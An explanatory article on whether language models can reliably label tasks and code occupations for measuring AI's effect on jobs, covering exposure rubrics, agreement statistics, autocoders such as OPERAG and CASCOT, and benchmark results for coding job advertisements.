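# Can language models reliably measure AI's effect on jobs? Accuracy, bias and use in policy monitoring

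## How AI exposure indicators are made

An AI exposure indicator is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work artificial intelligence could do or speed up. It is usually an exposure score from 0 to 1 for a task or an occupation. Economists and statistical offices compare these scores with data on employment, pay and vacancies to see whether the more exposed jobs are changing differently from the rest. They use the scores as a proxy because nobody has detailed measurements of how workers use AI on the job, according to *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a column from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth.

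Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now supply many of the labels used to calculate the scores. They can label thousands of tasks quickly and at low cost. Using them also means that ratings of what language models can do often come from a language model.

### Jobs as lists of tasks

Exposure scores rest on the task-based view of work, which Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) developed in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* to study the spread of computers. They treated work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, doing a calculation or passing on information. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Computers replaced people in routine tasks and made people more productive at nonroutine ones, such as solving new problems or managing others, because that work uses calculation and information,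 which computers made cheaper. In US data for 1960 to 1998, Autor and his co-authors found that computerisation was associated with less routine work and more nonroutine mental work, even within the same occupation.

On this view, a technology can take over one part of a job and raise the value of another, so a single rating for the whole job hides most of the changes within it. The details of this view date quickly. The paper's examples of tasks that programmed rules could not handle were driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on cheques, and machines now do both.

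### O*NET and the occupation codes

Most researchers who score tasks take them from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks done in them. It holds 18,796 task statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. O*NET's *Task Statements* page defines a task as "core" if it has a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, and as "supplemental" otherwise. The ratings come from people who do the job and from occupational experts. The Department updates them in batches, so some are much older than others. The August 2026 release, for example, included new data of this kind for 208 of the 912 occupations that have any, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

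Few countries have a list comparable to the American one, so researchers elsewhere often use it, although people with the same job title may do different things in another economy. Britain has a partial alternative in its Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers rate how important up to 44 general activities are to their job. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) built a British exposure score from those answers in *Nine Raters, One Index*.

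Occupation codes link task lists to data on how many people hold a job and what they earn. The US version of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) sorts all workers into 867 detailed occupations, which are grouped into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. Britain has its own SOC. The international counterpart is ISCO, whose 2008 version has 436 occupations at the finest level and 10 major groups at the top, according to the registry Aristotle Metadata. A paralegal, who prepares cases and documents for lawyers, has the code 23-2011 in the US system and falls under 3411 in ISCO. Conversion tables called crosswalks connect the systems, but codes rarely match one to one.

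### One occupation, from text to statistic

To measure paralegals' exposure to AI, for example, a researcher gives the O*NET list of paralegal tasks to a rater, which may be a person or a language model. The rater labels each task according to a rubric, a set of written instructions and categories. A fixed rule turns each label into a task score, and the occupation's score is a weighted average of the task scores. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports a score of 0.53 for paralegals, based on labels that GPT-4 made in 2023.

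The occupation code 23-2011 then links the 0.53 score to official job counts and wage data. Mouchel and his co-authors used such links for every occupation to calculate that 36.2 million US workers, 27.7% of the total, were in occupations that scored above 0.5 on the GPT-4 labels.

Hiring data need one more step, because a job advertisement has a title and a text but no occupation code. Assigning the code, for example by deciding that a "litigation support assistant" is a paralegal, is called occupation coding. Software that does this without a person is called an autocoder, and language models can do it too. An advertisement with the wrong code is counted among the vacancies of the wrong occupation, and an analyst will then match it to the wrong exposure score. Henseke and colleagues used the UK statistics office's published counts of online advertisements by occupation and district to compare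 hiring before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Another group of indicators uses records of what people type into AI systems. A language model reads each conversation and assigns it to an O*NET task or work activity. Anthropic has built a measure this way from conversations with its own model, Claude, and Microsoft has done the same with its Copilot assistant. Conversations can be hard to assign because the same request, such as one to shorten a witness statement, could come from a paralegal, a lawyer or a journalist. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) that such measures do not directly observe whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job.

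Language models may be used to code job advertisements, rate tasks and sort records of AI use. The consequences of an error depend on the step at which it occurs.

### The rubric for rating tasks

Before researchers used language models to rate exposure to AI, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne trained a classifier on experts' judgements of whole occupations, and Michael Webb compared the wording of AI patents with that of task descriptions. Edward Felten and colleagues linked progress in particular AI applications to the abilities an occupation requires, such as oral comprehension or a steady hand. The International Labour Organization surveys these methods in *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026).

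The rubric that most later work has adopted comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which the journal *Science* published in 2024. Its test is about time. Could a worker with access to a language model finish the task in half the time or less, at equal quality? Equal quality means that the person who receives the result would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped. The rater has to picture a worker of average skill with a laptop, and a model that takes in and puts out text, handles about 2,000 words of context and has no facts from the past year unless the user provides them. There are four classes:

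- E0, no exposure. The model does not halve the time, or it lowers the quality. Repairing equipment after an inspection belongs here, and so do tasks that depend heavily on personal contact.
- E1, direct exposure. An ordinary chat window is enough to halve the time, as with translating a text, editing it or writing computer code.
- E2, exposure through further software. The model alone is not enough, but it is easy to imagine a product built on it that would be, for instance one that searches a law firm's past cases and drafts memos.
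- E3, exposure through images. The saving depends on a system that can also read or create pictures.

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for their analysis. They called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because annotators would find it easy to apply. Henseke and colleagues later used a 25% threshold.

Some of the rubric's worked examples show how much judgement goes into a label. Negotiating a contract is labelled E2 because each side could write down its position and have a model propose a settlement, although many people would first have to accept this approach. Prescribing an antihistamine is also E2, even though a doctor must still make the final decision. A rater who gave more weight to habit, law or liability could easily have labelled both tasks E0.

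The human ratings came from the authors and from annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew language models well but knew much less about most of the occupations, a weakness the authors acknowledge. They mostly rated 2,087 general work activities, often without seeing which occupations the activities belonged to. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 pairs of task and occupation in the O*NET release of the time, using a slightly reworded rubric. Researchers were still using GPT-4's labels for employment analysis in 2026. A later section covers how well they agree with the human ratings.

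### From labels to a score

The scoring rule is short. A task in E0 gets 0 and a task in E1 gets 1. A task in E2 or E3 gets the integration weight, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much credit to give for a speed-up that needs further software. The usual choice is 0.5. The occupation's score is then the sum, over all its tasks, of

weight of the task × score of the task,

where the task weights add up to 1. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Mouchel and colleagues used estimates of how workers divide their time, derived from survey answers about how often they do each task.

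Take a paralegal whose job consists of five tasks. The tasks, the time shares and the labels below are all invented.

| Task | Share of time | Class | Adds at weight 0 | Adds at weight 0.5 | Adds at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft standard letters and clauses | 0.25 | E1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Search the firm's old cases and summarise them | 0.30 | E2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Interview witnesses in person | 0.20 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
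| Sort scanned photographs and exhibits | 0.10 | E3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Carry papers to the courthouse | 0.15 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupation score | 1.00 | | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The job and the technology are the same in the last three columns. Yet a report that counts occupations above 0.5 as "highly exposed" would exclude this one at the usual integration weight and include it at a weight of 1. The score reaches 0.5 at a weight of 0.625. The choice of task weights matters much less in this case. If the first three tasks are core and the other two supplemental, the score at an integration weight of 0.5 is 0.44 instead of 0.45.

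The weight given to additional software also changes national totals. In the published version of *GPTs are GPTs*, about 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by a language model with a simple interface. That share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and either is close to meaningless when quoted without its assumption. The section on validity discusses whether any evidence could establish the right weight.

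### Exposure, adoption, automation, augmentation, displacement

Public debate runs these five words together, and the invented paralegals can pull them apart. Say a country has 100,000 of them.

According to the table, the paralegals' exposure is 0.45, which does not depend on whether any law firm has bought an AI product. Adoption is the share who use AI at work, so if 30,000 of the 100,000 paralegals do, it is 30%. Automation means that the user hands the task over ("write this letter"), while augmentation means that the user and the system work on it together. If paralegals hand the task over in a quarter of their requests, automation makes up 25% of their use and augmentation 75%. Displacement is the loss of work to the technology. If firms cut 2,000 paralegal posts because software now does the searching, displacement is 2% of the original posts. Employment still grows by 4% if cheaper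 legal services bring in enough new clients to create 6,000 other paralegal posts.

None of these figures can be inferred from another. Firms may not find it profitable to use AI on an exposed task, and the ILO points out that exposure measures leave out relative wages, which directly affect that decision. Eloundou and colleagues' definition of exposure covers both AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. BLS gives a similar warning about its own exposure categories and adds that they don't forecast jobs, wages or productivity. For example, customer service representatives and web developers both have "very high" exposure, as TechInformed reports, but BLS expects employment through 2035 to fall by 5% for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers.

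### How to judge a set of labels

Accuracy is the share of a model's labels that match reference labels, which trained people assign and an evaluator treats as correct. If a model gives 850 of 1,000 job advertisements the same label as the trained people did, its accuracy is 85%. Reliability is how consistent a measurement stays when the rater, prompt or run changes. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure.

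Exposure ratings can be reliable without being valid. The ILO notes that language models may overrate their own abilities because their training text is optimistic about AI. If all models share this bias, their ratings will agree but be too high, and averaging them will not correct the error. Accuracy can only be measured against reference labels, which occupation coding more or less has and exposure ratings lack. Eloundou and colleagues write that neither their human labels nor GPT-4's should count as the definitive truth. For exposure, researchers can mostly report only how well raters agree.

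Raw agreement can flatter. Suppose two coders sort 200 advertisements into "legal" and "other", and each calls 20 of them legal. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because nearly everything is "other". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders agreed 91% of the time, but they would be expected to agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

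For scores on a scale, researchers often prefer a rank correlation, which compares only the order in which two raters put the items. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, so two raters can have a correlation of 1 even if one scores every item much higher than the other. The common version, Spearman's, equals 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) for n items without ties, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks.

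| Occupation | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Paralegal | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Accountant | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Translator | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Both raters put the five occupations in the same order, so every rank difference d is 0 and the rank correlation is 1. But A's average score is 0.29 and B's is 0.57. A scores no occupation above 0.5, while B scores three above it. They therefore agree on whether an occupation is above 0.5 in only two of the five cases. That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0.

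If two raters rank occupations in the same order but give them different exposure scores, an economist can use either one to test whether higher-ranked occupations lost more jobs. A ministry counting highly exposed workers can't use them interchangeably, because the count depends on the scores themselves. Henseke and colleagues found a less clear-cut version of this pattern when they had nine language models rate British jobs. The models' rankings were much more similar than the levels of their scores.

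## How well people and software agree when coding occupations

Statistical offices and health researchers have coded occupations by hand for decades, and many have checked how often two trained people choose the same code. These agreement rates are the benchmark for language models. A model that matches the reference labels 60% of the time may be as good as a second trained coder or much worse, depending on the text and how detailed the codes are.

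### How trained coders work

A coder usually starts from a survey answer, often only two to four words long and sometimes misspelt. The coder looks for the closest match in the classification's coding index, then applies written rules if the case is unclear. The index gives a definition, typical tasks and example job titles for each occupation. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that only the examples listed in the index have a definitive code, so coders may disagree about other descriptions.

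Some occupations in ISCO-88, the 1988 version of the international classification, are hard to code because people's answers leave out the details that separate them. ISCO-88 puts directors of larger companies and managers of small ones in different groups, but people who write "manager" rarely mention the size of the company. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks do nearly the same tasks at different skill levels, which a short answer seldom reveals. Job titles can also mislead. A British social survey once showed a sudden rise in the number of able seamen because McDonald's restaurants were calling their staff "crew members".

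Coders therefore use whatever other information they have, such as the employer's name, its products or the person's earlier jobs. Two coders can follow the same rules and still assign different codes, and one coder may code the same answer differently in a later session. So even the reference labels depend partly on judgement.

Agreement also depends on the level of detail. ISCO-88 has 10 major groups, 28 sub-major groups, 116 minor groups and 390 unit groups, and each level adds a digit to the code. If an answer is too vague for a full code, the coder can fill the remaining digits with zeros, so 4100 means an office clerk of unspecified type. Two coders who agree on all four digits must also agree on the first three, so agreement can never rise as digits are added. The choices also get harder, because a coder who can easily tell a clerk from a machine operator may struggle to tell a typist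 from another kind of office clerk.

### How often two coders agree

Langezaal and colleagues report that inter-coder reliability in earlier studies ranged from 44% to 89%. Some of that spread comes from how well the coders were briefed. Kromhout and Vermeulen (2001), in *Application of job-exposure matrices in studies of the general population*, found that agreement rose from 69% to 89% when coders had clear instructions for making decisions. *Methods and feasibility of collecting occupational data for a large population-based cohort* reports that two raters in a large US study of stroke coded 20,427 jobs and agreed on the four-digit code for 74% of them and the two-digit code for 78%.

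Other studies found lower agreement. *How Standardized is Occupational Coding?* (Massing, Wasmer and colleagues, 2019) compared the codes that several German agencies had given to the same survey answers. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only about 0.5 at four digits. Some differences were systematic, so two agencies' data could show different mixes of occupations. The agencies also disagreed about which answers were impossible to code. In *Intercoder-reliability for coding occupations according to ISCO-88*, professional coders and a research team chose the same code about half the time for the jobs of 300 graduates' parents.

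In both surveys and job advertisements, agreement falls as occupation codes become more detailed. *Artificial intelligence exceeds humans in epidemiological job coding* reports kappas for expert coders of 0.59 to 0.76 at the broadest level and 0.40 to 0.56 at the most detailed. Pairs of experts who coded job advertisements for *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics* (2024) agreed on the first digit in 86% of cases and on all six digits in about 67%. Some advertisements fitted more than one occupation, and an expert gave several codes to 32 out of 1,000.

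*Classifying Open-Ended Reports* (Conrad, Couper and Sakshaug, 2016) found that coders agreed less often on longer job descriptions than on shorter ones. It compared the codes that two people had separately assigned to descriptions from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. In a follow-up experiment, extra length reduced agreement when the job term was easy to classify and slightly increased it when the term was difficult. Massing and colleagues also found lower reliability for longer answers.

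Conrad and his co-authors then asked coders to explain their decisions aloud. Some relied on informal rules about superficial features of the description. Coders who use the same rule can agree on a code that is wrong. If a language model learns to copy coders' habits, its measured accuracy may improve even if its codes describe people's jobs no better.

The most useful human benchmark for judging software comes from AsiaLymph, a study of lymphoma and leukaemia in Eastern Asia with more than 36,000 job records. In the manual coding, which took about four years, two centres coded every job independently and a third coder settled the disagreements. The coders could see each person's job title, tasks, employer, products and full work history, and were trained to look up companies online. Even so, the centres agreed on only 51% to 56% of the four-digit codes, and agreement reached 77% at one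 digit (Wan, Ge and colleagues, 2023, *Automated Coding of Job Descriptions From a General Population Study*).

### How autocoders work

The simplest autocoders match text. CASCOT, from the University of Warwick, compares a job title with the entries in a coding index, checks how many entries could match and how similar they are, and gives its choice a confidence score from 0 to 100. Other autocoders use supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns which words go with which codes from thousands of descriptions that people have already coded. The algorithm also learns those people's coding habits, and it can assign only codes that appear in the examples.

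Developers usually test such software on descriptions held back from the dataset used to develop it. Langezaal and colleagues list accuracies of 46% to 79% from these tests, but the 79% is for coding industries, and the highest for occupations is 74%. On other datasets, accuracy falls to between 17% and 26%.

Most of the evidence for that fall comes from Wan and colleagues, who ran three autocoders on the AsiaLymph descriptions. CASCOT matched 26.0% of the four-digit reference labels, AUTONOC 20.3% and LabourR 17.7%. The programs were at a disadvantage because they read only job titles, in English translation, while the human coders had the fuller records in Chinese. Wan and colleagues also had to convert the programs' output from other classifications to ISCO-88, but found that this probably made little difference.

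A disagreement between a person and a program does not show which of them is wrong. Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues, in *Measuring and Detecting Errors in Occupational Coding*, used CASCOT to recode the Dutch answers in a European survey of older people. They treated CASCOT's codes as the benchmark and concluded that 28% of the survey's original codes for people's last jobs, and 30% for current jobs, were wrong even at the one-digit level. Wan and colleagues instead treated the human codes as correct, and on that basis CASCOT got 42% of the one-digit codes wrong.

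### Confidence thresholds and human review

The UK Office for National Statistics has described three ways to use software for coding, which *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) summarises. Software can code everything, code only the cases in which its confidence is above a threshold, or suggest codes to a person who decides. The same paper cites Schierholz and Schonlau, who compared seven occupation-coding algorithms on five datasets and found that the choice of algorithm mattered less than the data and the quality of the original coding.

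The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses software to assign many of the occupation codes in its survey of workplace injuries and illnesses, which collects about 300,000 descriptions a year. A typical record might give the job title "RN" and describe the worker helping a patient into a wheelchair, for which the correct code is 29-1141, registered nurse. Software assigned 26% of the occupation codes in 2014 and 90% in 2019, but only 65% in 2020. These figures don't measure the software's accuracy.

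The Bureau of Labor Statistics first used its autocoder only to review codes, then gradually expanded its role. The first version used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting categories, and had trouble with context ("a man fell on a car" is a different accident from "a car fell on a man") and with misspellings such as "lansaper" for "landscaper". The agency later switched to neural networks, and in 2021 to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Spain's statistics office also maintains an automatic coding tool, according to *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025).

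Thresholds work only if the confidence scores are reliable, and scores that are reliable on one dataset may not be on another. CASCOT's developers reported that about 80% of its codes matched manual ones when the score was above 40. In AsiaLymph, 28.7% of codes with scores of 40 or more matched. Raising the threshold to 80 increased the match rate to 43.2%, but only 22% of the jobs passed. An office that relied on the published figure and set the threshold at 40 would have automatically accepted two-thirds of the codes, most of which differed from the manual ones.

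It is safer to have the same software suggest codes to a human coder. *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2025) compared five expert coders' work with and without software that suggested codes. The software cut their workload by 37.5% with no loss of validity. Coders may still accept a plausible but wrong suggestion, and the risk is probably greater when a language model adds a persuasive explanation.

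Language models are also harder to fit into a threshold system. Langezaal and colleagues note that the confidence these models state and the probabilities they assign to words are poor guides to whether a code is correct. An office can correct for this by comparing the model's confidence with a sample that experts have coded, but this requires expert time that the office hoped to save.

### Coding with retrieval and a language model

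Langezaal and colleagues designed their 2026 system, OPERAG, to work without examples coded by experts. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first finds relevant reference text and then gives it to a language model along with the question. The reference text is the ISCO-88 coding index, which the researchers divided into 523 entries, one for each occupational group. The system codes a job in three steps:

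1. A program converts each index entry into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It does the same with the job description, including the tasks, employer and products, and picks the 30 closest entries.
2. A language model, Qwen3-14B, reads the 30 entries and a set of coding rules, and lists the five most likely codes in order. It does this five times, because its answers vary from run to run.
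3. The same model reasons through each of the five lists and chooses one code from it. The code that it chooses most often is the final answer.

The researchers tested OPERAG on 36,062 AsiaLymph descriptions. The table shows how often, in per cent, OPERAG and the three older autocoders matched the reference labels.

| Digits compared | LabourR | AUTONOC | CASCOT | OPERAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8 | 48.8 | 58.1 | 70.7 |
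| 2 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 51.4 | 64.7 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 30.8 | 33.3 | 55.8 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 20.3 | 26.0 | 42.6 |

OPERAG did much better than the older software at every level. Part of its lead must come from having more information, since the older software was given only job titles. Its accuracy falls faster towards the end of the code. The second digit was right in about 92% of cases where the first was right, but the fourth was right in only 76% of cases where the first three were.

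Many errors begin before the language model is involved. In 12.2% of cases, the correct code was not among the 30 entries from the first step, so the model could not choose it. The second step ranked the correct code in the top five in 69.4% of cases and first in 41.4%. The final step raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 42.6%.

Langezaal and colleagues describe this as approaching human performance, because the coding centres agreed with each other on 51% to 56% of codes. But that comparison favours OPERAG, because the 42.6% measures agreement with the final codes, after a third coder had settled the disputes, while the human figure measures agreement between two centres before that. If the centres agreed on 51% of jobs and the third coder always sided with one of them on the rest, the centres would match the final codes about 75% of the time on average (51% plus half of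 the remaining 49%). The true figure could be lower, since the third coder could have chosen another code, but the gap between OPERAG and a trained coder is probably wider than nine points.

OPERAG had disadvantages too, since it worked from translations and could not look up companies. It was also wrong on many jobs because it was more specific than the human coders, who did not give a full four-digit code to 28% of the jobs. The coders put 7.1% of all jobs under 6110, the general code for market gardeners and crop growers, and OPERAG matched only 3.9% of these. It gave nearly half of them the code 6111, for growers of field crops and vegetables, which alone lowered its overall accuracy by more than three percentage points.

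The researchers chose a small model that runs on consumer hardware, because health data often cannot be sent to an outside company. They expect that a larger model could do better. They have tested the system on one dataset and one classification, so its accuracy elsewhere is unknown. The next section covers how well language models code job advertisements, which are longer and use more standard terms.

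Accuracy also varied greatly between major groups. It was 84.4% for the armed forces and 69.8% for professionals, whose job titles tend to be distinctive. OPERAG correctly coded 95.1% of primary school teachers, for example. Accuracy was 38.0% for clerks, 27.8% for technicians and associate professionals, and 13.6% for legislators, senior officials and managers. Most people in this last group were directors and chief executives. OPERAG usually classified them as managers of small companies because the descriptions rarely gave the company's size, which even a better model could not have recovered from the text alone.

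These weak groups matter for research on AI and jobs, which focuses largely on office work. An overall accuracy figure can hide that the software performs worst on the occupations of most interest.

### When a wrong code matters

Researchers often use occupation codes only to look up other information about an occupation. Health researchers use them to find workplace hazards in a job-exposure matrix, a table that rates each occupation's exposure to, for example, dust or solvents as none, low or high. Economists look up AI exposure scores in much the same way. A wrong code does no harm in these lookups if it leads to the same value as the right one.

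Langezaal and colleagues looked up hazards for both the reference codes and OPERAG's codes, then compared whether each job counted as exposed. The results agreed in 89.9% to 98.6% of jobs for the 12 hazards in one matrix, and in 92.0% for electric shocks, which they took from another matrix. The older CASCOT software matched only 26% of the four-digit codes, but Wan and colleagues' results imply that it assigned the median hazard correctly in about 89% of jobs.

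The main reason is that most occupations are unexposed to any given hazard. Software that confuses a bookkeeper with an accounting clerk still gets pesticide exposure right, because neither job involves pesticides. But the rarity of exposure also makes high accuracy easy to achieve. Only 11% of the AsiaLymph jobs involved chlorinated solvents, so a program that labelled every job unexposed would be right 89% of the time, compared with 93.9% for OPERAG.

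When only exposed workers are counted, OPERAG still identified 97.7% of those exposed to herbicides, but just 72.7% of those exposed to aromatic solvents, which are found in some paints and glues. The herbicide figure is probably high because OPERAG tended to confuse one kind of crop grower with another, and both are likely to use herbicides. With solvents, mistaking a house painter for a plasterer, for example, could remove the exposure from the data.

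OPERAG undercounted jobs exposed to aromatic solvents by about 12%, even though its accuracy over all jobs was 89.9%. According to the reference codes, 8,635 jobs involved these solvents. Based on the published percentages, OPERAG missed about 2,360 of them and wrongly added about 1,280 others, for a total of roughly 7,560.

Hazard exposure, which is contact with something harmful at work, differs from AI exposure, but for both, how much a coding error matters depends on the difference between the scores of the correct and assigned occupations. For example, if bookkeepers had a hypothetical AI exposure score of 0.60 and accounting clerks had one of 0.64, confusing them would barely change an average but would change a count of workers in occupations scoring above 0.62.

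The accuracy figures of 90% or more do not apply to AI exposure scores. Hazard ratings are zero for most occupations, so many wrong codes leave the rating unchanged, but AI exposure scores are spread along a scale, and almost any wrong code will shift them a little. The hazards in these matrices are also found mainly in manual jobs, so confusing two kinds of office worker rarely changes a hazard rating but could change an AI exposure score.

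Social status scores are a closer comparison for AI exposure scores, because both place every occupation on a scale. Massing and colleagues calculated status scores from the codes assigned by the different German agencies. The reliability of the scores was 0.82 to 0.90, although kappa for the codes was only about 0.5. Most disagreements were evidently between occupations of similar status. AI exposure scores may be equally robust, but occupations of similar status can involve different tasks. Researchers could test this by comparing the AI exposure scores produced by human and software codes for the same jobs.

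Such a test would also have to check whether the errors go in one direction. If software mistakes each of two occupations for the other equally often, the effects on their job counts largely cancel out. OPERAG put most of the directors it misclassified into one group, managers of small companies, so those errors did not cancel out, and more data would not fix that.

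## Coding job advertisements with language models

Survey respondents often describe their jobs in only a few words. An online job advertisement may contain hundreds, but many of them concern the employer, the benefits or the equal opportunities policy. Tym and Żerebecki point out in *Online Job Advertisements Classification Using Encoder-like Large Language Model* that the text about job requirements is often shorter than the rest, and that the employer's description of itself can mislead a classifier. There are also too many advertisements for people to read. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has collected and classified about 200 million since July 2018, according to its page *The Web Intelligence - Classification Challenge*.

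This invented advertisement has several of the usual problems:

> Finance Hero. Join the AI-powered payroll company that is changing how Europe gets paid! You will record invoices and payments, draft the monthly accounts for our finance director and welcome visitors at the front desk. Some bookkeeping experience is a plus. Free lunch every day.

At least three codes in ISCO-08, the current international classification, are possible: 4311 (accounting and bookkeeping clerks), 3313 (accounting associate professionals) and 4226 (receptionists).

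### How a model chooses a code

The simplest method is to give a language model the advertisement and ask for an occupation code. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (2026), a study of how AI is changing the labour market, did this with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The study used a single prompt, with no coded advertisements as examples, to request the skills, the start date or deadline, the SOC code and a short summary. The model was to leave the code blank if no occupation fitted.

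A model used in this way must have learned the classification in training. Achananuparp and Lim (2025), in *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification*, tested seven models on the 1,016 occupations in O*NET-SOC, O*NET's more detailed version of the US classification. They gave each model an occupation's title and asked for its eight-digit code. GPT-4o gave the right code for 91% of the occupations, GPT-3.5 Turbo for 67% and the much smaller Llama 3 8B for only 8%. The test dates from October 2024, and current models would probably score higher.

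Real advertisements are harder to code than official job titles. Li, Kang and De Bie (2023), in *LLM4Jobs*, asked GPT-4 to code 100 advertisements from the US job site Indeed. Its first choice was right for 51% at the three-digit level of the occupation code and 28% at the four-digit level. Incorrectly recalled codes probably explain some of that drop, since the best version of the researchers' own system, which could look up the official definitions, scored 43% at both levels.

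Retrieval systems, such as OPERAG, look up the official entries, so the model does not need to remember codes. Some let a language model choose among the entries found, while others take the closest one. The search works better when promotional text is removed from the advertisement. In one version of Li and colleagues' system, which takes the closest entry, accuracy at four digits rose from 23% to 43% when a model first summarised each advertisement's duties.

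Achananuparp and Lim search with the model's own first guess:

1. The model sees one worked example, which includes the official description of the correct occupation. It then guesses an occupation for the new job and explains the guess in similar language.
2. A program compares the guess and explanation with all the official titles and descriptions, and picks the ten closest.
3. The model ranks the ten, and the top one becomes the code.

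A wrong code in the first step does little harm if the explanation is close to the right description. Without the search and the ranking, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 49% of the time, and Mistral Small, a smaller model, was right 4% of the time. With them, accuracy rose to 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 77% for Mistral Small. Access to the official descriptions made up for most of the weaker model's missing knowledge. The order of the candidates can still affect the result because, as Langezaal and colleagues note, language models tend to favour some positions in a list.

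The third method is fine-tuning, or training an existing language model further on advertisements that already have codes. Rony and Patman (2024), in *Standard Occupation Classifier*, trained separate models on the title, the description and the skills in British advertisements, then combined their predictions. They used BERT and similar models, which are older and smaller language models that can process only about 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A common solution for longer texts is to cut the middle, which may remove some of the duties.

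Fine-tuned models need little computing power to code millions of advertisements, but they need many training examples of each occupation. *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics*, by Maciej Beręsewicz and colleagues, uses Polish data in which almost a third of the occupations have fewer than ten examples. Their classifier estimates the probability of each one-digit occupation group, then of each smaller group inside it, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of a full code. Using the hierarchy this way improved accuracy by one or two percentage points.

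A classifier's probabilities can also improve estimates of how many advertisements belong to each occupational group. Suppose a classifier gives "Finance Hero" a 60% chance of being a clerk's job and a 40% chance of being an associate professional's. If 100 advertisements have these probabilities, assigning each to its most likely group gives 100 clerks and no associate professionals. Adding up the probabilities gives 60 clerks and 40 associate professionals, which is a better estimate if the probabilities are accurate.

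### Where the codes go wrong

A model that relies on memory may return a plausible code that does not exist in ISCO-08, such as 4315 for "Finance Hero". A program can catch this error by checking each code against the official list.

Outdated codes are harder to catch. The code 3433 meant bookkeepers in ISCO-88 but means gallery, museum and library technicians in ISCO-08. A model that mixed up the two versions would classify a bookkeeper as a museum technician, and the code would pass the check. Revisions also affect fine-tuned models. Rony and Patman note that statistical offices revise the SOC systems about every ten years, and that codes from the British 2010 version may not translate directly into the 2020 one. A classifier trained on the old codes needs new labels before it can assign the new codes.

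The title "Finance Hero" gives little information, so the model has to rely on the description. But the description opens with a sentence about payroll software, and a model that gives it too much weight could code the job as payroll clerk or even software developer. To address this, Tym and Żerebecki trained a separate model to recognise sentences about job requirements and remove the rest.

Seniority is as hard to judge in job advertisements as in survey answers. An accountant is a professional (major group 2) and an accounting clerk is a clerical support worker (major group 4), but their advertisements may use similar words. Confusing the two makes even the first digit of the occupation code wrong. An advertisement for a "Finance Hero" with "some bookkeeping experience" could be for either job.

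The front-desk duties add a second role. A written rule could settle which role counts, such as the one that takes the most time or needs the most skill, but the advertisement does not give the time spent on each. Other advertisements cover several separate jobs, such as a cook and a waiter. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) used ChatGPT to check whether each advertisement was for more than one job. An analyst can then split those that are, but splitting would make no sense for a single job with mixed duties.

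Human coders may not notice that an advertisement is ambiguous. The experts in Beręsewicz and colleagues' study found more than one suitable code for only 59 of about 10,000 advertisements, even though two experts coding the same advertisement often chose different codes. A model may similarly hide the ambiguity by giving such an advertisement the same code every time.

### Benchmark results

The published results come from tests that differ in their classifications, reference labels and scoring. Some tests used job advertisements, and others used job titles from résumés.

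| System | Texts | Reference labels | Codes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 asked directly, in Li and colleagues | 100 US advertisements | Two annotators, with a third to settle disputes | ISCO-08, 4 digits | 28% accuracy |
| Best version of LLM4Jobs, in Li and colleagues | The same 100 | The same | ISCO-08, 4 digits | 43% accuracy |
| Rony and Patman | UK advertisements from 2020 | A labelled sample | SOC, fourth level | Up to 61% accuracy |
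| Winner of Eurostat's challenge | 26,000 EU advertisements in several languages | A "gold standard" set of labels | ISCO-08, 4 digits | 0.58, with partial credit |
| Achananuparp and Lim | 11,920 job titles and company names from US résumés | GPT-4o's choices | O*NET-SOC, 8 digits | 81% accuracy |

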